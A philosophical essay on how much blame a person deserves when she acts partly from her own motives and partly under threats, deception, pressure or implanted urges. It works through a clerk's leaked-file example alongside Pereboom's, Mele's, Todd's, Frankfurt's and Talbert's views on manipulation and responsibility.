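# Degrees of Responsibility When an Agent Acts Partly on Its Own Reasons and Partly Under Manipulation

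## What it means to act partly on one's own reasons and partly under manipulation

A person is morally responsible for an act when her relation to it makes her open to blame or credit for it. Philosophers often study clear cases, in which a person either acts freely and knowingly or acts because someone else has taken control of her mind. But in many real cases of wrongdoing, a person wants to do the wrong thing, at least a little, and someone else threatens her, lies to her or pesters her until she does it. The question is then how much blame she deserves.

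Dana is a clerk at a law firm. A man calls and asks her for a client's confidential file. Dana dislikes the client, who has been rude to her for years, and part of her would be glad to see him embarrassed. She sends the file. There are four possible versions of the caller's part in this.

- The threat: the caller knows about a mistake Dana made last spring, and he will get her dismissed for it unless she sends the file.
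- The impostor: he claims, convincingly, to be a fraud investigator with authority to see the file. Dana is supposed to ring back and check. Pleased that the client may be in trouble, she doesn't bother.
- The nagging: he rings eleven times in two weeks, by turns friendly and hurt. Late on a Friday she gives in, telling herself that the client has it coming.
- The implant: without Dana's knowledge, the caller has used some device to plant in her a strong urge to send the file. She could resist it with effort. Disliking the client, she doesn't make the effort.

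In every version, her dislike is part of why she sends the file. The stories don't specify how much it contributes, or whether she would have sent the file without it or without the caller.

### How the caller gets his way

A threat changes Dana's options. Before the call she could protect the file without suffering for it, and now she can't, though her thinking about that choice may be perfectly sound. The philosopher Joseph Raz distinguishes this kind of coercion from manipulation, which he says leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). Strictly, then, the threat coerces Dana rather than manipulating her, but her case still belongs with the others because she too acts partly for her own reasons and partly because of someone else.

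As a working definition, manipulation is influence that steers a person by deceiving her, exploiting a weakness or altering her motives, instead of offering her honest reasons. Philosophers have not settled on a better one. Some treat manipulation as trickery, which fits the impostor's case because he gives Dana a false belief and lets her act on it. Others define it as hidden influence, which also fits the impostor's case but fits the nagging badly, since Dana knows exactly what the caller wants and how he is trying to get it.

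Nagging looks more like pressure. This approach places manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver hold that pressure becomes coercion when it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it. By that standard, a feeble threat against Dana would count as pressure but not coercion, so the line between the threat and the nagging is less sharp than the list above suggests.

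How pressure works matters for blame. Michael Cholbi suggests that it wears down the target's resistance to temptation until she forms an intention at odds with her considered values. Robert Noggle thinks it succeeds when the target acts akratically, against her own better judgement. If Noggle is right, the nagged Dana knows she is doing wrong while she does it, whereas the deceived Dana may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Noggle's claim as still unproven.

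The implant involves bypassing, which means producing an act without going through the agent's own beliefs, values and deliberation. The caller bypasses Dana's reasoning when he plants the urge, but the sending of the file does not wholly bypass it, because she could have resisted and had a grudge that kept her from trying. Purer examples have to come from philosophers' thought experiments. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, cites Alfred Mele's story of Beth, an academic whose dean hires psychologists to brainwash her into being a harder-working scholar. Such stories do not describe everyday influence. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising are the usual real-world candidates for bypassing, but writers on the subject have almost certainly exaggerated their power greatly.

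Everyday manipulation usually depends on the victim's reasoning. In one of Gorin's cases, a candidate who privately doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at his rallies to win religious voters. This works only if the voters infer that he shares their values and that they therefore have reason to vote for him. In another case, James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who believes that life would be pointless without God. James gives him the best arguments against God's existence, intending him to kill himself, and after careful reflection Jacques does. This second case is borderline under the definition above, because the arguments are good and James exploits no lapse in Jacques's thinking, but the first case is enough to make the point.

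The impostor relies on Dana's reasoning in the same way. She has to reason that investigators may see files, that this man is an investigator, and that he may therefore see this one. A clerk who could not draw that conclusion would be harder to fool. Because a manipulated agent's act usually does come from her own thinking, any case for blaming her less has to rest on something else, and philosophers have only begun to look for it. They have written at length about the wholesale reprogramming of minds, but few have asked how ordinary manipulation affects freedom and responsibility.

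### Blame, excuse and mitigation

A person can cause a harm without being responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. Her ignorance puts her responsibility, or at least her blameworthiness, in doubt. People are also responsible for many morally neutral acts, for which they deserve no blame. An agent's blameworthiness is how much blame she deserves for a wrong act, and it depends on both her responsibility and how wrong the act was.

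An excuse removes blame for a particular act. Others can still demand decent treatment from the excused person, but she did not flout that demand on this occasion. Philosophers call small children exempt rather than excused, because nobody can reasonably make the full demand of them. Mitigation reduces blame without fully excusing the person.

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate mitigation with two friends who each break a promise to collect you from the airport. Marcia has been depressed and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film that he had already seen many times. Marcia's explanation may not fully excuse her, but it should soften your resentment in a way that Thomas's should not. All four Danas can claim at least the same mitigation as Marcia. Whether any of them deserves a full excuse is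 a harder question, which is treated separately in criminal law through defences such as duress.

One possible reason to go easier on Dana is reduced control over the act. This is the natural plea for the nagged Dana and for the Dana with the implanted urge, who both know what they are doing but have trouble stopping themselves.

The deceived Dana would plead ignorance. A common proposal is that ignorance does not excuse when it is the agent's own fault. Dana skipped the call that would have exposed the impostor, so her ignorance looks like her fault. Gideon Rosen, Neil Levy and Michael Zimmerman set a stricter condition, on which such a lapse is culpable only if the agent knew at the time that it was wrong. On their view, whether Dana is to blame depends largely on whether she thought "I really ought to check" before deciding not to, or never had the thought. Knowledge also comes in degrees.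 She might have been certain that the man was genuine, or have had a doubt that she preferred not to look into.

The wrongness of the act can also vary, and the threat's most obvious effect is to reduce it. Sending the file to save one's livelihood is less bad than sending it out of spite, and if the caller had threatened Dana's child, sending it might not have been wrong at all. Coates and Swenson raise a further possibility, that responsibility falls as an obligation becomes more onerous to meet. If so, the threat would reduce Dana's blame in two ways. Control, knowledge and wrongness are worth keeping apart because Dana could deserve the same reduced blame on different grounds in two versions of the case, and even an excellent theory of control may not help explain how the impostor affects Dana's blame.

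### The minimum of control

Philosophers have focused mostly on control, largely because of determinism, the thesis that the distant past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including Dana's sending the file. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out two arguments for this view. The argument from alternatives is that a person acts freely only if she could have done otherwise, and under determinism nobody could have. The argument from sources is that a free act must originate ultimately in the agent, but under determinism the conditions that guaranteed the act existed before she was born.

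Compatibilists hold that agents can be responsible even if prior causes determine all their acts. Critics object that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, and many compatibilists answer with a story that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and will interfere with his deliberation to force him to do it if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers and does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Incompatibilists reply that Black could be sure what Jones was about to do only if something already determined it, and whether Jones could be responsible in that case is the question in dispute. The debate continues, but it led many compatibilists to focus on what actually produces an act rather than on what else the agent might have done.

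Manipulation makes the argument from sources harder for compatibilists to answer. Suppose Dana acts partly on her own reasons and partly on an urge that someone implanted in her. If the urge undermines her responsibility because it came from outside her, an incompatibilist will ask why a deterministic upbringing doesn't undermine everyone's.

*Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, offers the most influential account of the control that responsibility requires. On this account, an agent has that control when her act comes from a mechanism that is her own and moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is the process that leads to the act, which for Dana is her practical reasoning, in whatever state the caller has left it. To apply the test, we hold that process fixed, imagine different reasons for keeping the file, and work out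 what she would notice and what she would do.

Reasons-responsiveness has two parts, receptivity and reactivity. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require it to be regular, meaning that the reasons the agent would recognise must form a pattern an outsider could understand, and some must be moral reasons. Coates and Swenson explain the requirement with a case modelled on one of Fischer and Ravizza's. Eric is thinking of buying a Super Bowl ticket. He sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to, but he would not see a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as one. Eric has evidently failed to grasp what counts against paying $1,000, and recognising this one reason does not show that he is receptive in the way responsibility requires.

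Fischer and Ravizza require much less of reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. They ask only for weak reactivity, which requires at least one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, trace this leniency to the claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to any reason to do otherwise can react to every such reason. Many critics have attacked this claim, and Fischer himself later argued that the theory could survive without it.

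The low bar produces odd-looking results. Mele imagines Fred, whose fear of leaving home is so severe that he has not gone out in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. He would have left if the house had been on fire, so he meets the bar, but Mele doubts that he is responsible. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) stand by the result. They say Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible, and they distinguish him from a person with irresistible urges and from one whose brain someone else controls like a marionette. They add that they would not be inclined to blame him. This is a fair answer to Mele, but it leaves most of the difficulty to a theory of blameworthiness, which they acknowledge they have not supplied.

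Receptivity also raises a problem. Todd and Tognazzini describe Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise yours. His overall pattern of recognising reasons seems regular enough to count as receptive, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. If the pattern is too odd to count, he escapes responsibility for slapping other people too, which is also wrong. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the agent must at least be able to recognise the reason that counted against what he did. Their example is fanciful, but a patient manipulator might produce something close to it by influencing Dana until she cares about every client's privacy except this one's.

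All four Danas appear to be responsive enough. Had any of them believed that the caller meant to burn down the client's house, she would presumably have hung up, and one such scenario suffices for weak reactivity. The implant raises a separate doubt about whether the mechanism is still Dana's own, but as far as reasons-responsiveness goes, she is in Fred's position, with an urge she did not choose and could have resisted. So the test groups all four with a Dana who sent the file from pure spite, without any caller. It was designed to separate responsible agents from the rest, and requiring more reactivity, as Michael McKenna proposes, would only change the threshold. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility is all or nothing and that blameworthiness comes in degrees, while Coates and Swenson think both come in degrees. Either view still needs an explanation of why one Dana deserves more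 blame than another.

Philosophers have given four main answers. Some hold that Dana deserves less blame, or none, when what moved her came from someone else's manipulation. Others hold that she is fully responsible for what she judged and chose, however she came to judge and choose it. A third group thinks her responsibility depends on how hard it was for her to recognise and act on the good reasons for keeping the file. A fourth holds that she is responsible for the share of the action that her own reasons caused.

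## The view that a manipulated origin removes or reduces responsibility

Alfred Mele describes two killers who are alike when they act and differ only in how they became that way. Comparing them is one way to test whether the origin of a motive matters. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he tortured animals with some misgivings, and he freely set about hardening himself until the misgivings were gone. Today he stalks and kills a homeless man. Sally went to bed last night as one of the kindest people on Earth. While she slept, a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's but left her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but she thinks it over, finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and kills him that afternoon.

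Sally reasons about as well as Chuck does, and from the same values. Yet many people will blame Chuck and not Sally, as De Marco and Cyr (2024) expect in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. If this difference in blame is justified, no theory that bases responsibility only on the agent's mind around the time of the act can be correct, because the two minds match in every respect relevant to such a theory. This is the best argument for holding that origins matter in themselves, since it works even if Sally isn't confused, rushed or unable to stop. But it relies on a reaction to something that has never happened to anyone, and it gives people who don't share that reaction no reason to accept its conclusion.

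### From remote control to ordinary determinism

Derk Pereboom thinks this kind of reaction applies far beyond Sally's case. He uses cases of manipulation to argue that if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything. His argument consists of four stories about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) quotes all four from Pereboom's 2001 book *Living Without Free Will*.

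In every story Plum is supposed to meet the conditions that leading compatibilists have set for responsibility. *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument* (Demetriou 2010) lists five. Plum acts in character. No irresistible desire drives him. His desire to kill White agrees with his desires about which desires to have. His deliberation is moderately responsive to reasons. He can also understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them, but selfish reasons weigh heavily with him, and on this occasion he acts on them.

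- Remote control: neuroscientists created Plum and can manipulate him by a radio-like technology. Just before he begins to reason about his situation, they push a series of buttons that make his reasoning selfish, and they directly produce his every state from moment to moment.
- Programming: neuroscientists created Plum but cannot control him directly. Instead they have programmed him to weigh reasons selfishly much of the time, and in his present circumstances the programming guarantees that he will kill White.
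- Upbringing: Plum is an ordinary human being. His family and community trained him rigorously to be exactly as selfish, when he was too young to prevent or change it, and the training guarantees the killing.
- Ordinary determinism: nobody manipulates Plum. He grew up normally in a deterministic world, he is exactly as selfish as before, and prior causes lead him to kill White.

Pereboom expects his readers to agree that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists work him by remote control. He then argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes between one story and the next. Programming is remote control with a time lag, and a rigorous upbringing is programming spread over years. If that is right, anyone who excuses the remote-controlled Plum must excuse the ordinary one. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give the general form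 of such arguments, which for Plum comes to this:

1. The manipulated Plum is not responsible for killing White.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility separates him from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary agents in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do, and compatibilism is false.

An obvious objection, suggested by William Lycan, is that Plum may escape blame in the earlier stories because he is another person's puppet. That excuse would not carry over to the story without manipulators. Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed spontaneously, without a designer, and that induces the same states in Plum. He thinks Plum is no more responsible than before, so the human manipulators can't have been what excused him. According to Pereboom, the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that his act results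 from a deterministic process that traces back to factors beyond his control, which is also true of Plum in the ordinary world. Matheson thinks the argument doesn't need this appeal to the best explanation, since the conclusion already follows if the stories don't differ in any relevant way.

Some compatibilists hold that even the remote-controlled Plum is responsible, a reply that belongs with the view that agents are fully responsible for what they judge and choose. Others hold that Plum is responsible in some of the stories but not in others. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes this as Fischer's initial strategy and points out that it requires a plausible condition on responsibility that Plum fails to meet in some of the stories.

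Demetriou argues that if the neuroscientists directly produce every state of Plum's reasoning, it is hard to see how Plum can also regulate his own behaviour. Either Plum controls his actions and the neuroscientists' interference is too weak to excuse him, or they control his actions and he fails the compatibilist conditions for responsibility. Matheson believes that at least one reading of the story escapes this dilemma, but Pereboom changed his argument in response to it. In a recent version, the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which puts him into a strongly selfish frame of mind. This makes him more clearly an agent, but it also makes him more like someone in a bad mood, which seems to weaken the reaction that he bears no responsibility at all.

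Something other than determinism may excuse Plum. De Marco and Cyr describe versions of these stories in which, just before the victim decides, there is a small chance that she will fall unconscious instead. Her decision is then undetermined, but she still seems not to be responsible for it. In a fuller version, manipulators give a sweet-natured woman a killer's values, and the past and the laws of nature leave open whether she will kill one of her twin neighbours, kill the other or pass out. She kills one of them, and again she seems blameless. In *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, Cyr concludes that if manipulation arguments reveal any problem, it is a problem for every theory on which people are responsible, not just compatibilism. Incompatibilists who believe in free will therefore cannot welcome this result, though people who doubt that anyone is ever responsible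 can.

Latham and Tierney (2021), in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, point to another difference between the stories. Determinism, if true, applies to everyone, whereas Plum is the only manipulated person in his universe. They argue that this difference matters, above all for followers of P. F. Strawson, who tie the nature of responsibility closely to our practices of holding one another responsible. In those practices, we respond differently to something that affects one person than to something that affects everyone. Readers who reject Strawson's approach will find this less convincing, but together these objections make the step from Plum to the rest of humanity look much less secure than the reaction to Sally.

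### Ernie and Mele's account of autonomy

In Mele's best-known story, the manipulation happens only at the agent's creation. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the state and laws of her deterministic universe, and she creates a zygote in a woman, knowing that it will develop into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people think that Ernie is not responsible for his act, or at least less responsible than Bernie. But Ernie grew up, formed his values and made his decision just as Bernie did. An incompatibilist will say that if Diana's design excuses Ernie, the unplanned causes that produced Bernie's zygote should excuse Bernie too.

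In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd points out that Diana isn't nervous, though she should be if she had given Ernie the freedom to do otherwise, because he might use it. Todd thinks the intuition that Ernie lacks this freedom is arguably stronger than the intuition that he isn't responsible. This is a problem for compatibilists who say that people could do otherwise even under determinism. It is less of a problem for those who took Frankfurt's story of Black and Jones to show that responsibility doesn't require alternatives.

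Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias question whether Diana is possible. They argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that a deterministic world would not permit this kind of manipulation, because the manipulator could not perfectly predict what her victim will do. De Marco and Cyr answer that people manipulate one another without perfect prediction all the time. That is true, but everyday manipulators have far less control over their victims than Diana has over Ernie.

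Mele's positive claim is narrower than Pereboom's and concerns people like Sally. Sally already had values of her own and the capacity to examine them, endorse them, and keep them or give them up. The psychologists bypassed that capacity when they implanted new values. She then decided to kill through her ordinary deliberation, so the bypassing occurred only in how she acquired the values. On Mele's historical account, implanting values in this way undermines a person's autonomy, and with it her responsibility for what she does because of them. Diana bypassed no capacity of Ernie's, because he did not exist when she made the zygote. Mele therefore allows that Ernie may be responsible where Sally is not, and Fischer holds that he is.

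The implanted values need not be wicked. In *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Cyr (2019) retells the story of brainwashed Beth with Beth as a student. To her surprise, she no longer wants to go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons for going and for staying, and stays to study. She weighs them properly, but she had no part in deciding how much each reason should count.

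Mele doesn't think bypassing always excuses an agent. In his example, Carl has promised himself to give up snacks for six months. Every day he gets a few resistible urges to eat one, and occasionally he gives in. Suppose a manipulator adds about one more urge a day by flashing subliminal messages at him, and Carl gives in to about 5% of these. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on which kind of urge led to it. Defenders of bypassing accounts therefore need a further condition. In De Marco and Cyr's rough version, an agent is not responsible for an act that results from attitudes changed by bypassing if the change was significant. In ordinary manipulation, where somebody shifts a single belief or a mood, whether the agent is responsible then depends almost entirely on what counts as significant.

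### Todd's argument from mitigation

Most people who argue about Plum and Ernie ask whether they are responsible, yes or no. Patrick Todd thinks incompatibilists have made their own task needlessly hard by putting the question that way. Suppose you witness Plum killing White. You know nothing about any neuroscientists, and you rate the blame he deserves at 7 out of 10. Then you learn that neuroscientists programmed him. The usual incompatibilist line is that your 7 should fall to 0. Todd's claim is that it only has to fall. As De Marco and Cyr set out the argument, with Plum here in place of Ernie, it runs:

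1. If the programming reduces Plum's blameworthiness, then determinism by itself reduces blameworthiness.
2. If determinism by itself reduces blameworthiness, then compatibilism is false.
3. The programming does reduce Plum's blameworthiness.
4. So compatibilism is false.

Many people who think Plum is still blameworthy will accept that he deserves somewhat less blame. A compatibilist who denies this has to say that learning about the neuroscientists should make no difference to how blameworthy we rate him. The argument's weaker step is the claim that compatibilism fails if determinism merely reduces blame, since compatibilists say only that determinism and responsibility can coexist. Todd defends this step by asking what about determinism could reduce blame without removing it. A compatibilist might answer that under determinism our characters come partly from factors beyond our control.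 But under determinism they come entirely from such factors, and Todd says that if coming partly from them is enough to reduce blame, coming entirely from them should be enough to eliminate it. It also doesn't help to say that determinism takes away some of our alternatives, because it would take away all of them.

Hannah Tierney replies that Todd's argument helps compatibilists. If responsibility comes in degrees, they can say that manipulation reduces Plum's responsibility without eliminating it. They no longer have to claim that a man programmed by neuroscientists is as responsible as anyone else, which was the most embarrassing part of answering Pereboom. Justin Capes also argues that compatibilists can accept that determinism mitigates responsibility.

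Khoury, in *Manipulation and mitigation* (2013), thinks that Tierney's reply fails on its own terms but that Todd's argument also fails. According to Khoury, a compatibilist can construct an equally powerful parallel argument for compatibilism. Since Todd is raising the objection, matching his argument is enough for the compatibilist. Tierney has since answered Khoury.

An argument parallel to Todd's could support compatibilism. Someone who lowers her rating from 7 to 4 still believes that Plum deserves some blame. If nothing relevant separates him from ordinary people in a deterministic world, then they deserve some blame too, and compatibilism is true. So the judgement Todd asks for helps his opponents as much as it helps him, unless he can show independently that determinism could never merely reduce blame. His challenge about partial and complete causes is meant to show this. It has some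 force, but it depends on the assumption that Plum's rating falls because he had no control over where his character came from, and a compatibilist can say that it falls for some other reason.

Part of Todd's argument still holds and bears directly on Dana's case, even though he has not refuted compatibilism. If Plum meets all the compatibilists' conditions but deserves even slightly less blame, those conditions omit something that matters to blame. Fischer more or less concedes this when he says, in a remark Demetriou quotes, that the remote-controlled Plum is morally responsible but not blameworthy.

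Montminy and Tinney, however, trace Plum's reduced blame to how hard it is for him to do the right thing. An ordinary upbringing could make it equally hard, so the missing factor need not be the origin of his motives. Their explanation doesn't carry over to Sally and Chuck, who would presumably find it about equally hard to refrain from killing, so anyone who blames Sally less than Chuck has to appeal to their histories. But in Mele's example Chuck deliberately made himself callous, and some of his extra blame may be for that earlier choice and not for the killing, which is how Michael McKenna accounts for such differences. A fairer comparison would be between Sally and someone who grew up with Chuck's values through no fault of his own, and there the difference in blame looks much smaller.

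### Being subject to another person's will

Other philosophers hold that the victim is less to blame because the victim is carrying out someone else's will. De Marco and Cyr call these manipulator-focused views, and their 2024 survey covers the main versions and the difficulties of each. Such views have an advantage over Mele's in Ernie's case. Diana bypassed none of Ernie's capacities, but she intended him to do what he did, whereas nobody intended Bernie to do anything.

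Gideon Yaffe imagines a prisoner whose captor has kept him in a dark room since early childhood to make him too docile ever to threaten a certain monarch. He compares this man with another who suffers the same confinement through misfortune. If the first prisoner began to develop some independence, his captor would correct him. Nobody would correct the second prisoner, so the first has fewer possible lives open to him. But a manipulator doesn't have to stay around. The psychologists who altered Sally could have died as soon as they finished, and she would seem no more to blame. Black also stands ready to correct Jones in Frankfurt's story, yet Jones seems fully responsible. It looks as though the manipulator must actually intervene to reduce responsibility.

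Robyn Repko Waller adds that requirement. On her view, a person deserves less blame for an act if someone else effectively intends her to do it and brings it about by intervening, provided she did not deliberately get that person to intend it. These conditions fit both Ernie and Carl, if Carl eats a chocolate bar because a friend who finds him cranky suggests it. Waller can say that the friend's suggestion reduces Carl's responsibility only very slightly, but her conditions give no reason why the reduction should be slight for Carl and large for Ernie.

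Marcela Herdova thinks a person loses responsibility to the extent that she is another's tool. Typical marks of this include that the manipulator secretly ensures that the victim acts in certain ways, has an interest in the outcome, and could have made the victim act differently if he had wanted to. Carl's manipulator with the subliminal messages shows nearly all of these marks. But suppose that Sally's psychologists bungle their work and she kills another neighbour, Henry, instead of George. Several of the marks disappear, because nobody wanted Henry dead. Herdova may therefore have to treat Carl as a better candidate for an excuse than this Sally, yet Sally seems no more to blame for killing Henry than she was for killing George. The bungled killing is also a problem for Waller, whose conditions don't apply to it, and for Eric Christian Barnes, who holds that manipulators reduce their victims'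 freedom by communicating to them what to do, which leaves them less room for creativity.

Deery and Nahmias use a theory of causation to define the source of an act as the earlier factor most dependably connected with it. The connection is stronger when changing that factor would change the act in predictable ways, and when the connection would hold under more changes in circumstances. On this account, the source of Bernie's act is his own decision, while the source of Ernie's is Diana's decision. If Ernie's sister texted him just after he made up his mind to say that she had landed on Mars, he might be so proud that he forgot what he was going to do, and his decision would not lead to the act. Diana, however, would have foreseen the text and designed the zygote differently, so her decision is the better predictor of what Ernie does. This at least explains why a powerful manipulator should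 matter more than a friend who makes a suggestion.

Deery and Nahmias's account also gives odd results in cases involving luck. Mac is driving a truck that carries a machine for altering people's values. The truck hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the machine's button, and the signal strikes Claudia, a gentle woman asleep on the bus alongside. She goes home and kills her neighbour. If Mac had no plans for Claudia, the source of the killing appears to be her own decision, and on this account nothing about its origin excuses her. If she was his next target, he would have used the machine on her anyway, so his intention becomes the source and she has an excuse. De Marco and Cyr think it strange that her responsibility should depend on what Mac had in mind, even though she goes through exactly the same thing either way.

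All these views have trouble with cases in which a natural event changes someone as a manipulator would. An electromagnetic storm passes over the house of Natalie, who was just as sweet as Sally, and changes her overnight in much the same way. She wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. Since she is not subject to anyone's will, defenders of manipulator-focused views cannot reduce her blame on that ground, and they are often happy to accept this. But it is hard to accept, because Natalie and Sally start with the same character, undergo much the same change and reason in the same way, and neither could have foreseen the change. If Sally has an excuse, it is difficult to see how Natalie could lack one merely because a storm changed her rather than a person. Xiaofei Liu argues that cases like Natalie's favour manipulator-focused views, but De Marco, writing alone, concludes that they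 give a defender of bypassing no reason to switch to such a view.

De Marco and Cyr do not dismiss manipulator-focused views. They think that every existing view has some counterintuitive result, and that for bypassing accounts it is that Ernie has no excuse. That seems easier to accept than the result manipulator-focused views face, because nobody is likely to meet a man designed by a goddess, whereas Natalie's case is fairly close to that of a patient whose character changes after a brain injury.

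### The verdict on Dana

Unlike the narrower views, Pereboom's argument doesn't distinguish between the four Danas. If it succeeds and determinism is true, none of them deserves blame, and neither does a Dana who sends the file out of spite without any caller.

On Mele's account, the origin of the urge makes little or no difference to the responsibility of the Dana with the implant, even though hers is the only case that clearly involves bypassing. The caller planted a single urge that she could have resisted and left her values as they were, which puts her closer to Carl than to Sally. If she deserves less blame, it is because the urge was strong, and an equally strong urge of her own would have reduced her blame just as much.

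The impostor relies on Dana's reasoning, so Mele's account gives her no excuse beyond ordinary ignorance. On Waller's view, her responsibility is somewhat reduced, because the impostor meant her to send the file and his lie brought it about. For Deery and Nahmias, the answer would depend on how skilled the impostor is. He might count as the source of the act if he had a ready answer to every possible doubt, but not if he succeeded only because the clerk happened to be careless.

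The caller who nags is a little like Yaffe's captor, since he rings again every time Dana fails to do what he wants, but he cannot ensure that she will give in. Waller would lower Dana's blame here too, though by Waller's own conditions the eleven calls are no different in kind from a friend's suggestion.

The threat doesn't change Dana's values or give her any desire, since she wanted to keep her job before he called. Waller's conditions are met again, but they don't seem to explain her excuse. She would have had the same excuse if an accident had left her able to save her job only by sending the file, because refusing would still have meant losing her job.

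None of this applies to Dana's grudge. She came to dislike the client in the ordinary way, over years of rudeness, and the caller had nothing to do with it. If he had also implanted the dislike and removed whatever made her care about keeping clients' secrets, she would be in Sally's position, and on Mele's account she would not be responsible for sending the file.

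## The view that agents answer in full for what they judge and choose

On Harry Frankfurt's view, Sally is as responsible for killing George as Chuck is for killing the homeless man. Frankfurt holds that how freely a person acts does not depend "on the origin of the conditions which lead him to choose". De Marco and Cyr class this as the most hard-line reply possible to manipulation arguments, because it denies that manipulation reduces responsibility at all.

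For Frankfurt, responsibility depends on a person's attitude towards her own desires. He imagines a drug addict who is glad of his craving, though he would take the drug even if he weren't, and another who has the same craving but hates it. Frankfurt holds the willing addict responsible because he has made the desire his own by endorsing it, while the unwilling addict may have an excuse. By this test Sally resembles the willing addict, since she examined her desire to kill and found that it suited her. Fischer and Ravizza object that brainwashers could have installed the endorsement together with the desire. Frankfurt replies that Sally would still be responsible.

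In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) agrees with Frankfurt's conclusion but thinks Frankfurt's argument invites that objection. If a desire becomes mine when I endorse it, we naturally ask what makes the endorsement mine. Talbert starts instead from what people respond to when they blame someone.

### Blame and the regard an act expresses

Strawson (1963) argues in *Freedom and Resentment* that resentment responds to the attitude behind an injury as well as to the injury itself. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent it much more in the second case. Philosophers call the attitude behind an act the quality of the agent's will, meaning the goodwill, ill will or indifference towards others that the act expresses.

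Strawson then looks at what people say to soften or remove resentment. Excuses such as "He didn't know" and "They left him no alternative" suggest that the agent did the harm without the ill will it seemed to show. With people who are exempt, such as small children, we tend to give up resentment and think about how to manage, treat or train them. Strawson calls this the objective attitude.

He spends less time on a third kind of plea, which includes "He wasn't himself", great strain and post-hypnotic suggestion. In these cases he thinks we will not resent the person for what he did, "or at least we shall feel less". This is only a passing remark, but it allows for mitigation.

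Quality of will also allows for degrees more generally, because someone can answer in full for a judgement that was not very bad. A clerk who gives away a client's file out of spite treats harm to him as a benefit. If she does it to keep her job, she puts his privacy below her livelihood, which may be wrong but is much less hostile. If she believes that an investigator is entitled to the file, she may care about the client as much as she should. So a threat or a lie can reduce blame by changing how much ill will the act shows, without making the act any less hers. This also explains why a clerk who acts under a threat to her job would have the same excuse if an accident had put her job at risk instead.

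### Beth's contempt for Ann

Talbert applies this idea to Beth, the brainwashed academic, who now has the values of a more productive colleague, Ann. Suppose Beth's new ambition leads her to injure Ann deliberately to hold up Ann's research. Beth knows what she is doing and has decided that her own career matters more than Ann's safety. Talbert argues that if we tell Ann she has no grounds for blaming Beth, we are asking her to think of the injury as an accident or a mauling by a wild animal. But Beth was a calm, reflective adult who held Ann in contempt.

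Mele would say that the contempt isn't really Beth's, because brainwashers put it there. Talbert answers that values belong to a person, in the sense relevant to blame, when they function as values normally do, by shaping her judgements about what she has reason to do, which in turn explain her actions. Beth's new values function this way, and she has no others to act on.

This argument doesn't imply that every manipulated person is blameworthy. In the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, brainwashers control what soldiers say and do in a way that bypasses the soldiers' values, so their actions express no attitude of their own. An implanted urge can work similarly. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagines having an urge to turn on any radio he sees is off, although he doesn't want to listen to anything and sees nothing good about having it on. If an urge like that were strong enough to overwhelm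 someone, it would excuse her however she came to have it, so these cases don't show that history matters in itself.

A person usually sees something to be said for acting on a desire, though she may still think, all things considered, that she shouldn't. Gary Watson says that when people give in to a strong desire they are typically "not so much overpowered by brute force as seduced". Seduction needs some cooperation from the person seduced, and Talbert concludes that it explains bad behaviour without normally excusing it.

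Talbert also questions the contrast between Chuck and the woman who wakes up with Chuck's values. Chuck is supposed to be responsible, unlike her, because he made himself callous. But someone who sets out to become a cold-blooded killer presumably already finds that life attractive, and Chuck did not choose to find it attractive. If he must be responsible for his present values to be responsible for what he does, it seems he must also be responsible for the earlier values that led him to choose them, and so on back into childhood. Compatibilists already accept that everything about us may result from factors beyond our control, so Talbert thinks they have no good reason to stop tracing values back at any particular point.

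This is a serious problem for any account that requires people to have made their own values. It is less serious for Mele if he requires only that nobody bypassed the capacities a person already had. Nobody bypassed Chuck's, so Mele would not need to look further back. Mele would still have to explain why people are excused when someone bypasses those capacities but not when they never had any control over their earliest values.

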